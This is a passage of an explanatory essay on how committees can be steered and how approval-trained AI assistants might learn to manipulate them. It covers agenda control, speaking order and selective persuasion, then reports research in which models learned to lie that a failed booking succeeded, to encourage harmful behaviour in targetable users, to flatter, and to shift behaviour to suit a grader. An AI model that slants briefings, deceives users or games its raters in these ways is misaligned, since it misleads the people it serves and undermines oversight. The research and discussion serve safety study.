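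A mistake about how the members change their minds can do more damage. Suppose that they keep half the weight on their starting opinions, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen example, and so settle at about 0.70, 0.54 and 0.36. If they then take a majority vote in which each says yes at 0.6 or above, the product loses by two votes to one and the manufacturer needs B. Solving the model for B's final opinion gives

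0.25 × (A's start) + 0.64 × (B's start) + 0.11 × (C's start).

If the members are stubborn, raising B's starting opinion by about 0.09 would win the vote. Changing only A's opinion would require a rise of 0.23, which is impossible because A starts at 0.8 and the scale ends at 1. If the members instead reach agreement by averaging their opinions, A is the best target.

### Who speaks, and when

Fershtman and Segal's *Social Influence in Legal Deliberations* (2021) studies juries, parole boards and panels of judges whose members have the same evidence but weigh it differently. The paper's "designer" is a person who controls the procedure and wants a particular result. In one version of the model, each member speaks once and takes account only of earlier speakers.

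For example, suppose each member of the safety panel moves halfway from their own opinion to the average of the opinions they have heard so far. The panel then decides by majority, and members vote yes if their opinion is 0.6 or above.

| Speaking order | A's opinion | B's opinion | C's opinion | Votes to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1 |
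| C, B, A | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |

The product passes only in the first order, in which B hears A's case before C speaks. If approval must be unanimous and each member then says yes at 0.5 or above, the best order is A, C, B. It is the only one of the six possible orders that works, because C has to hear A alone to reach 0.5. Fershtman and Segal prove more generally that, with three members who respond to others in the same way, the designer should always open with the strongest supporter, then call the middle member under majority rule or the strongest opponent under unanimity.

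The designer may also control who takes part. On a parole board of three, a designer who wants more releases should insist that the most lenient member joins the discussion. If release requires all three votes, the most cautious member should join too, because discussion will soften that member's view. If two votes are enough, the designer should let the most cautious member vote without attending, since that member's arguments would only make the middle member warier. Adding supporters to a committee can lose the vote, because a new member who only mildly favours the designer's choice may make the others less enthusiastic about it.

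The published version, *Social influence in committee deliberation* (2024), adds a chair who decides after taking advice. If the advisers all start from the same view and the chair from another, the chair stays closer to their own position when debating the advisers one at a time than when debating them together, because in a group the advisers also reinforce one another. An assistant that manages the chair's calendar could therefore affect a decision by proposing separate meetings.

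All this assumes that the designer knows every member's views and that the members say what they think. A designer who mistakes C for the middle member will choose the order A, C, B for a majority vote and lose it. A larger committee has many more possible orders (362,880 for nine directors), and a search through that many will tend to find ones whose effect the model overestimates, just as a search through thousands of drafts does. In a free discussion, where people speak repeatedly and interrupt, the first speaker would probably gain less.

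### The order of votes

Voting can give a chair power even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three directors have to decide whether their company should buy a rival, build its own product or wait.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Buy | Build | Wait |
| Patel | Build | Wait | Buy |
| Weber | Wait | Buy | Build |

Jones and Weber prefer buying to building, Jones and Patel prefer building to waiting, and Patel and Weber prefer waiting to buying. Every option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. If the directors vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants to buy the rival only has to schedule the vote between building and waiting first.

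*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that when proposals can vary in two or more respects, such as price and timing, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any proposal to almost any other. In theory, this gives great power to whoever chooses the sequence of votes, who could even lead the committee to a proposal that every member likes less than some available alternative.

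Actual chairs have much less power than this suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the chair must know everyone's preferences, and that members must vote for each new proposal even if they barely prefer it to the last. The chair may also need an impractical number of votes on proposals that swing wildly between extremes. Moving a committee towards the centre of its members' views is fairly easy, but moving it away gets harder the closer the committee is to having a proposal that no other can beat. Procedure can limit the chair further, since British and American parliamentary rules normally put the status quo in the final vote. If the final vote must include waiting, Patel and Weber will vote the purchase down.

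Members can also look ahead. Patel, who likes buying least, may see that if building wins the first round, buying will win the second. By voting to wait instead, Patel gets a second choice rather than a third. A chair who expects this can schedule buying against waiting first and put building in the final round. Weber will then vote to buy, knowing that waiting would lose to building, and the purchase goes through. But if the directors simply vote for what they like, the same agenda leads to building. The chair therefore has to predict whether the directors will look ahead, as well as what they want.

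Theorists have often concluded that such strategic voting greatly reduces the chair's influence. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that these theorists considered only one type of agenda, in which options are voted on in successive pairs, and that Congress often uses others. Once the theory covers all the common types, the agenda has influence even over strategic voters.

In a small committee, one wrong entry in the table of preferences can remove the power to steer the result through the order of votes. If Weber actually prefers building to buying, building beats both alternatives and wins in any order, provided that everyone votes for what they like. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew out of a large flying club's decision about which aircraft to own, concluded that controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control some group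 decisions, but that nobody yet knew how wide that range of decisions was.

### Who learns what

*Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) considers a sponsor who has a detailed report on a project and decides which committee members get to study it. Reading the report takes effort, but a member who reads it learns whether they personally would gain or lose from the project.

Suppose that two members must both approve a project, that each stands to gain or lose the same amount, that each sees a 40% chance of gaining, and that reading the sponsor's report takes little effort. At those odds, neither would approve without reading it. Their interests overlap, so if one gains, the other's chance of gaining rises to 70%. If the sponsor gives the report to both, the project passes only when both would gain, which happens 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the time. If the sponsor gives it to only one, the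 project passes 40% of the time, because whenever that member approves, the other agrees without reading the report. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

The sponsor can do better by hiding who has the report. Suppose it secretly gives the report to one member in five cases out of fourteen, to the other in another five, and to nobody in the remaining four. A member without the report can't tell whether the colleague has it. The chance that the colleague has read it and found good news exactly offsets the risk that nobody has read it, so the member has no reason to refuse. The project now passes every time nobody reads the report and 40% of the time somebody does, or about 57% of the time overall. One question between the members before the vote could prevent this, because they would refuse if they learned that neither had received the report. The simpler cascade is harder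 to disrupt by talking, since the member who read the report and liked it doesn't want a colleague to study it too.

The sponsor often does best to approach someone other than the keenest member. A member who is already enthusiastic will not bother to read the report, so the others learn nothing from that member's endorsement. In larger committees, Caillaud and Tirole look for an "informational pivot", the most favourable member who would still study the report and whose approval would then convince the person with the deciding vote. This member may start out opposed to the project. To identify the pivot, the sponsor must know how each member leans and how closely the members' interests match. A second member would refuse to follow the first if good news for the first raised the second's chance of gaining only to 45%, and there would be no cascade if their interests were unrelated.

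A sponsor can steer a committee even when everyone receives the same true information. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example that can be recast as a company decision. An acquisition will help one of three divisions, each equally likely, and the head of each division has a vote. The head whose division benefits gains 1.1, and the other two lose 1 each. If the heads learn nothing more, the proposal fails because each expects to lose 0.3. It also fails if they learn which division will benefit, because the other two heads vote against it.

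Management instead commissions a study that truthfully identifies one division that will not benefit, without reporting on the other two. The heads of those two now each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, so they vote for the acquisition and it passes two to one. The same happens whichever division the study identifies, so the acquisition always goes through, even though each of the three heads can expect to lose 0.3 from it before the study begins.

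Management has to estimate what each voter stands to gain or lose, and the margin for error here is small. If the gain were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the two remaining heads would expect to lose 0.05 and would refuse. Alonso and Câmara show that when the vote must be unanimous, such a study cannot leave any voter worse off on average, because management has to convince everyone and cannot assemble a different majority for each result. They note that company boards typically depend on reports commissioned by the chief executive, who is in much the same position as management in this example.

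### Whether groups are harder to steer

A group is harder to steer than an individual when its members make independent mistakes and most of them would resist the message. If a misleading paper has a 30% chance of winning over each of nine directors, independently of the rest, it has only a 10% chance of winning over at least five. But if each member is instead more likely than not to be persuaded, a majority vote makes the group easier to steer than any one of them. If the same paper had a 60% chance with each director, it would win a majority 73% of the time.

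The protection also disappears if the mistakes are not independent. Suppose all nine directors rely on one assistant's summary, and a slanted summary misleads either all of them or none. The chance of a wrong majority is then 30%, the same as for one director.

Diverse views protect a committee against some tactics and expose it to others. Members with similar interests are easier to move by a cascade, because one member's approval is good evidence for the rest. In Caillaud and Tirole's model, a closer match between the members' interests never hurts the sponsor. Members with conflicting interests are less likely to follow each other, but a sponsor can play them off against one another, as in the study of the three divisions. Their disagreement also gives a chair more scope to exploit the order of votes. A model of the committee may be most useful to a steerer for measuring how far the members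 disagree, which could guide the choice of tactic.

Discussion doesn't reliably correct mistakes either. In *Can Words Get in the Way?*, Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2016) fitted a model of deliberation to criminal cases decided by three-judge panels of the US courts of appeals, then used it to estimate how often the panels would have made mistakes if the judges had voted without talking. Discussion reduced mistakes when the judges tended to disagree beforehand or had rather imprecise information. Otherwise it tended to increase them, because a judge with sound information may abandon it after inferring that colleagues know something different. The researchers could not tell from the votes which situation the real panels were in, since a range of values for the judges' preferences and information fitted the record. Anyone trying to steer such a panel would face the same uncertainty.

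Deference is a more familiar weakness. If junior members wait for a senior colleague, as the two newer directors do, three votes may contain only one independent judgement. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* examines an extreme version through the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. It argues that the rule makes sense where a powerful person might have captured the whole court.

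If a court might have been captured, a single dissent can make a conviction far more credible. Suppose nine honest judges each reach the right verdict 70% of the time, independently. A unanimous vote to convict is then about 2,050 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent, and an eight-to-one vote about 377 times. If there is also a 5% chance that someone has captured the entire court, which will then convict regardless, the figure for a unanimous vote falls to about 1.8. The figure for eight to one stays at about 377, because a captured court never splits.

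A board that relies on one assistant is a milder case. The assistant's summary is presumably at least partly accurate, so a unanimous vote would still carry more information than one from a captured court. But the directors should not count their nine votes as nine separate checks. The Sanhedrin also had its junior judges vote first, before they could defer to anyone. Fixing the voting order in advance also prevents anyone from choosing it to suit a particular case.

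Open challenge helps because it brings out information that someone steering the committee would rather omit. The members who compare notes about the missing report defeat the sponsor's scheme, and a director who asks why the study named only one losing division might do the same. Private messages make such questions less likely, because nobody knows what the others have been told. An assistant could give each director a different, accurate reason to support the acquisition, and the directors might never notice that the reasons conflict.

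An AI system could also supply the challenge. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a trial of a language model that played devil's advocate in 12 groups of four people with unequal power. The trial looked at whether people felt safe to speak, whether they expressed their opinions and how satisfied they were with the process. It was small and was not designed to test whether a devil's advocate protects a group from someone trying to steer it.

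### Experiments with AI in human groups

There is good evidence that an AI system can change what a group decides. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best candidate for a job. Members had some facts in common, but each also had facts that the others lacked, so a group could easily agree on the wrong candidate unless its members shared what they knew. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against the emerging view, either in private messages to each member or in messages to the whole group.

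The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate was 32.6% without the model and 56.5% with it, and both the private and the group version produced a significant improvement. No version of the facilitator favoured a particular candidate, but the same techniques could be used to steer a committee. A facilitator given a candidate to promote and the facts supporting that candidate could encourage the members who held those facts and leave the others alone.

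An AI system can influence a group as an ordinary member. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), language models took part as ordinary members while groups developed shared conventions. They changed how strongly the groups agreed, what they agreed on and how much people felt that the result was their own. The effects did not simply grow with the number of AI members. A small proportion helped people agree faster without redirecting what they agreed on. The study also warns that a consensus formed under AI influence may look, from the outside, like one that people reached by themselves. Agreeing on a convention is simpler than deciding on an acquisition, where members have interests to defend and reasons to weigh.

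Some systems come closer to using the levers described above. The Habermas Machine already selects statements by their predicted appeal to each participant, although it does so to find common ground. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), which tested a language model as facilitator in 281 groups of five or six people, reviews earlier work with other kinds of program. One study used a neural network to change the connections between people in a network to promote cooperation. Another used a neural network to influence group dynamics in a task where members held different facts, as in the hiring experiment. Neither study involved a standing committee with its own history, rules and alliances.

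No researchers are known to have fitted a model to a real committee and then used it to steer that committee's decision. Doing so might be difficult, because most of the methods depend on predicting individual members, and the simulations of the US rate-setting committee were less reliable in predicting its members than in predicting its decisions.

Researchers could test this fairly with volunteer committees that meet many times. They could fit a model to the early meetings, use either the model or a coin toss to choose who speaks first in the later ones, and compare how often each method produced the intended result. It would be just as important to compare the model with a person who knows the members well. Experienced chairs and lobbyists have long used these tactics without a computer, so a fitted model adds to the danger only if it uses them better, more cheaply or in more committees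 than such people can.

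## Steering that no one intended

Suppose management never asks for a slanted paper, and the vendor trains the board's assistant by rewarding it for each paper a board approves, on the theory that directors approve good papers. The assistant can then earn the same reward for an approval by helping management improve the proposal or by changing how directors see it.

### How approval becomes a target

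Researchers study this problem with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The simplest diagram for the assistant is:

the assistant's draft → the directors' judgement → the assistant's reward.

A system has a control incentive over something, here the directors' judgement, if it can affect that thing and would gain reward by doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a simple test: a control incentive can exist only where a path of arrows leads from the system's action, through that thing, to the reward. The system must also be able to make the change, a condition that *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) added to an earlier definition. An assistant that cannot affect the chair's mood has no control incentive over it, even if the chair approves more deals when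 cheerful.

Suppose an ordinary paper wins approval 60% of the time. If the assistant improves the proposal, perhaps by finding cheaper finance, the approval rate rises to 65%. If it instead leaves the proposal alone and writes a summary that omits the target company's worst year, the rate rises to 75%. With a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the average reward is 0.65 for the improvement and 0.75 for the summary.

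Suppose also that each round of training makes a habit more common in proportion to the reward it earns. The odds of a selective summary over an improved proposal then grow by a factor of 0.75/0.65, or about 1.15, per round. Even if nobody at the vendor wants or notices the change, an assistant that starts by writing selective summaries 1% of the time will write them more than half the time after 33 rounds and about 95% of the time after 53.

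A single board could hardly teach the assistant this habit. It takes about 340 papers, 170 of each kind, to distinguish a 75% success rate from a 65% one with reasonable confidence. A board that considers eight papers a year would need more than 40 years to reach that number, but a vendor with thousands of client boards could collect that many in a single round of meetings.

Such behaviour can also arise without reward, because language models can pick up manipulative habits by imitating the human writing they learn from, as Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023.

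### Early evidence from recommender systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. Their main example is a news service scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. If the service is trained to predict only the next click, the incentive to change readers usually stays hidden, because the benefit comes later.

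Researchers tested how easily a change in training reveals an unintended incentive to influence later outcomes. A program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately but gained a full point on the next turn. A program trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then added an outer process that trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Many programs now cooperated, although the rewards were unchanged. In a simulated news service, the same outer process made readers' interests drift faster and further.

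Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained on long-term engagement. With simulated users, the long-term recommender scored 7.49 and the short-term one 5.71. When the researchers scored the same recommendations against users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99, so the long-term recommender's success depended on having changed its users' preferences.

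Both teams built their simulations so that recommendations could change people. The results show how the mechanism works, but not how often real services change their users in this way.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found the same mechanism in chatbots. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

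In another setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or theft. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. When the researchers had only 2% of users reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Paid raters are harder to target individually. A model in training usually has no information about which rater will judge its answer, so it can gain only from tricks that work on raters in general. A system that models its users doesn't have this limit, because it can treat each person in whatever way earns that person's approval.

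It also makes the behaviour hard to find. If a chatbot encourages 90% of its susceptible users, and they make up 2% of the total, a check of randomly chosen conversations will find the problem in only 1.8% of them. Satisfaction scores will not reveal it either, because the susceptible users are satisfied too. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, it scored no differently than before training.

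No real person took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, because a few such users are enough for the model to learn from.

### Flattery in real products

A milder case occurred in a real product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in most automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought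 it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

A sycophantic model agrees with or praises a user when the facts or good judgement call for something else. It steers the user's opinion of its answer, and may leave the user's other opinions unchanged or strengthen them.

Human approval explains only part of this unintended steering. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether people prefer agreeable answers in three collections of human ratings. In the collection with the strongest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. In the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

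*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the answers that earn the highest rewards. Training pushes a model towards those high-reward answers, so it can make the model more sycophantic even when people prefer sycophantic answers only weakly on average.

Automated judges can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking criteria for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised answers that challenged the user. The researchers trained a small model on criteria for 20 qualities they had picked because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when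 the criteria favoured the opposite qualities.

Information about the user made a bigger difference. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the invented user asking the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase again varied widely between models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

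Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations that 38 people had with a chatbot over two weeks. When they gave models a memory profile drawn from each person's conversations, the rate of overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1. When two of the models explained political topics, they reflected a user's views more strongly only if they could infer those views correctly. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts what to remember.

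In discussing its update, OpenAI said that memory made flattery worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The differences between models suggest that developers can largely avoid the problem.

### Models that learn what the judge rewards

A model may flatter only out of a habit that earned approval in training, but a model that responds to its beliefs about the judge can change its behaviour when the judge changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this second kind of behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

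Researchers trained two copies of each model version on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader (the automated process that scores a model's output) that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

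A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The copies differed only in what they had learned about the two sets of preferences, so the gap shows how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. The gap grew from 16 points to 78 as training continued.

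These graders were automated. If the same tendency carried over to human judges, an assistant could learn what a particular board rewards by reading its minutes, without needing thousands of votes. Companies normally add safety training before release, and the experiment does not show how much of the tendency would survive it.

### From one user to a committee

Nobody appears to have trained an assistant on the approval of a standing committee, so extending the findings from users to committees is an inference. The incentive to steer should carry over, because in both cases people judge the assistant's draft and their judgement determines its reward. But when eight directors on a board of nine are evenly split, the reward depends only on the ninth, so training could favour a slanted briefing for that director and fair ones for everyone else. An auditor who sampled the briefings could miss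 the slanted one, since the other eight would be fair.

An assistant that briefs directors separately could do harm through flattery alone. If it leans towards what each director already thinks, all nine will arrive at the meeting more confident than they should be and less willing to change their minds. This would weaken the discussion that might have corrected a mistake, even though the assistant favoured no particular decision.

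Systems that look for agreement raise a similar concern. The groups that used the Habermas Machine ended up less divided, which Tessler and colleagues take as a sign that some participants had changed their minds. They may have had good reasons, but a mediator trained to maximise agreement would be rewarded just as much for a statement too vague to reject. Suppose five of a company's nine directors would accept "buy the company if the price is below £40 million" and all nine would accept "pursue growth responsibly". The mediator would pick the second, leaving management free to decide what it meant. It is somewhat reassuring that the Habermas Machine tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight after participants had criticised the first statements. A search for agreement therefore need not favour the majority.

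### Acting on a forecast of the decision

A system can also influence a committee by acting on a forecast of the committee's decision before it is made. Suppose a board would refuse an acquisition because it expects the deal to lose £1 million. Its AI assistant wrongly forecasts approval and, to save time, arranges the loans and advisers before the meeting, with cancellation fees of £2 million. Refusing the deal would now cost £2 million, while going ahead would still lose only £1 million, so the directors approve it. This makes the forecast correct, and if the vendor retrains the assistant on the result, it will predict approval more confidently next time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle in general terms, under the name "performative prediction".

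A forecast can influence people even if nobody acts on it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people a box containing $1 and a second box that held either $3 or nothing. People could take both boxes or only the second. The researchers told them, falsely, that an AI system had predicted their choice and had put $3 in the second box only if it predicted they would leave the first. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet over 40% of people left the first box, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device had filled the second.

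These people chose alone, and the prediction affected their payment, so they had a reason to care about it. In a separate test with imagined situations, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI system's. A company secretary who tells directors how the vote will go may therefore influence them as much as a program would.

A forecaster with a good record may still have influenced the events it forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that forecasts can change outcomes and still be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Rewarding accuracy can even create an incentive to control outcomes. Suppose a board approves a deal 90% of the time when told to expect approval, and refuses it 80% of the time when told to expect refusal. A program rewarded only for accuracy would learn to forecast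 approval, although nobody had asked it to favour the deal.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) identifies ways unintended steering could arise, for example if a system compares possible forecasts by the score it expects from each. It proposes having forecasters compete so that one gains only what another loses. Making the board more predictable would then help a forecaster's rivals as much as itself.

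A system that fills gaps in a committee's instructions, as Critch and Krueger proposed, also acts on a forecast. The danger is smaller if the committee can easily reverse the system's choice.

### Remedies in training and what they cost

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the objective so that a system gains nothing by changing people. They call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what state it ought to be in, as with a person's political beliefs. Write *R*(*a*, *z*) for the reward when the system takes action *a* and the delicate thing is in state *z*. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises *R*(*a*, *z*(*a*)), where *z*(*a*) is the state that the action produces. The alternative is to maximise

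*R*(*a*, *z*(*d*)),

where *d* is a default action, such as doing nothing unusual. The system's own effect on the delicate state then drops out of the calculation.

In the simplest example, a robot must reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the shortest path. Pushing the person into the river earns 10 points, while going the long way round earns 1. With ordinary training, the robot pushes the person. The new objective calculates the robot's reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes round.

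The vendor of the board's assistant could calculate the reward as if the directors had read a plain, standard paper about whatever management was proposing. The improved proposal would still score 65%, but the selective summary would score only 60%, so training would favour the improvement. The vendor could not ignore every effect on the directors' beliefs, because a better proposal also wins votes by changing what directors believe about it.

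This remedy requires someone to decide what a standard paper looks like and then estimate how the directors would have voted after reading it. That estimate requires a model of the directors, which also makes deliberate steering easier. Farquhar and colleagues also show that when a system acts over several steps, experiments alone cannot generally establish the effects they need, so designers must rely on further assumptions or a simulation.

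An AI system can still influence people after the incentive to do so is removed. In a simulated recommender, the new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An assistant with no incentive to sway directors could still sway them through its habits of style.

A designer can instead penalise changes in people directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did this in their 2022 simulation by rewarding recommendations that would also suit users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. This prevented the most extreme shifts, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalty can also discourage changes that people would welcome. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to keep them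 as they are, and that good arguments and evidence ought to change minds. A board assistant with a strong penalty might leave out an important fact because it would change a director's vote.

Krueger and colleagues tried rotating programs between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of changing one group of users went to a different program. This worked in their simple games but not in their simulated news service.

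Williams and colleagues tried changing the training data. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

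The board example shows why this can happen. If a reviewer catches one in seven selective summaries and withholds the reward for those, the average reward for a selective summary falls from 0.75 to about 0.64, just below the 0.65 for an improved proposal. But a subtler summary that wins 72% of votes and gets past the reviewer 95% of the time still averages 0.68, so the reviewer has to catch subtle slanting almost as reliably as the obvious kind.

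After withdrawing its update, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help where people come to regret advice that pleased them at first. But measuring satisfaction over a longer period also gives a system more opportunity to gain by changing its users, as the simulated recommender did.

A vendor could reward the assistant for how acquisitions turn out instead of for approval. Results would take years, and luck would affect many of them. The reward would also still depend on the directors' judgement, because a deal can succeed only if the board approves it. The assistant would therefore have an incentive to steer directors towards the deals it predicted would do well, whether or not they agreed with its reasons.

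## Limits on building, sharing and informing the models

The training remedies change what a system gains by steering people, but leave it just as able to steer them. Other safeguards limit that ability. The strictest would be to build AI systems that contain no models of people. Milder ones allow such models but restrict who can have them and what the models can learn from.

### Building AI systems that do not model people

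In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged safety researchers to work more on AI systems that don't model people. Their main worry was that such models weaken people's checks on a system's work. They imagine a highly capable system that designs public transport for a new city. Its makers first test it on invented cities and review the designs, with the supporting arguments and figures. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows nothing about human judgement, but a system that models what people approve of may have found a design that merely appeals to the reviewers.

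Suppose 80% of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 97% of approved designs are then good. If the system can use a model of the reviewers to make its bad designs equally convincing, the reviewers will approve 90% of those too. Only 80% of approved designs are then good, the same share as before the review.

Leaving out human models would not remove this problem entirely. Developers who reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again will gradually favour versions that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when people review a design, while a system that models the reviewers can test designs against that model all the time.

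They also worry about mistakes in building a system. A programming error that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving system will make it fail at puzzles, but the same error in a system with a detailed record of what people want might make it pursue what they most want to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant add that only a small change could turn a system with accurate models of people into one that uses those models to manipulate them.

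Kumar and Garrabrant admit that doing without models of people is difficult. Developers often cannot fully specify a complicated task, so they rely on the system to learn from people what they meant. Even a transport plan involves people, since they will ride the trains. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and should decide which at the start.

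*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure that it considered nothing else. The system might help cure major illnesses while being much less able to trick anyone. But it could not help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without improving anyone's ability to control it. It could also create another system that did not share its restrictions.

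In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah agreed that modelling people brings a system closer to manipulating them, but doubted the remedy of keeping human models out. He argued that people who oversee a system's reasoning have to comment on its steps as well as its results, and the system learns about people from their comments. Developers who want to avoid this must give up this kind of oversight, and could end up with a system that reaches its answers in ways nobody has checked. Shah also thought that how much a system models people usually depends more on its task than on its training method. A system needs to know a great deal about people to do marketing, for example, but little to do physics.

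Garrabrant replied that a ban makes inspection easier. If a system is supposed to think only about physics, any sign that it is thinking about people is a warning, but if it is allowed to model its users, an inspector has to work out whether the modelling helps or manipulates them. The disagreement depends largely on how well people can learn to oversee an AI system's reasoning. Neither Garrabrant nor Shah expected the approach without human models to succeed. Garrabrant wanted more work on it because the alternatives also looked unpromising, while Shah was fairly optimistic about oversight.

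AI development has since gone the other way. Leading language models now learn from vast amounts of human writing, which Kumar and Garrabrant had named as a likely source of human models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that when Stanford researchers used interviews to simulate 1,052 people, the simulations also relied on the psychology and social science already embedded in the language model. If a company withheld three years of minutes from its board's assistant, the assistant would still contain a lot of information about how directors think.

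A company could adopt part of the idea by using two systems. One would evaluate the acquisition from the accounts, with no information about the directors, and the other would turn the evaluation into a board paper. The directors could ask to see the original evaluation, which would not be tailored to their habits. The evaluation might still use arguments that persuade people in general, and managers could still choose which figures to give the system.

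### Keeping detailed models out of circulation

If precise models of people do exist, Critch and Krueger see a reason for an independent testing institution to keep them private. The institution could use them to simulate the people an AI system will deal with and check how the system behaves before it deals with real people. To test the board's assistant, it might simulate several boards and check whether the assistant's papers make them approve more bad acquisitions. A vendor with a copy of the simulated directors could train the assistant to behave well only towards them. Critch and Krueger compare this to a student who knows the exam questions in advance and so doesn't need to learn the rest of the course.

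Keeping the files secret is not enough if a vendor can learn from the results. Suppose a manipulative assistant has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, and the vendor changes it slightly and resubmits it after each failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The tester could limit the number of attempts or simulate different people each time.

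Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in the test. If the simulated directors were too rational, like the twins that Peng and colleagues tested, an assistant that exploited real directors' weaknesses might pass. Only someone with access to the simulations could discover why.

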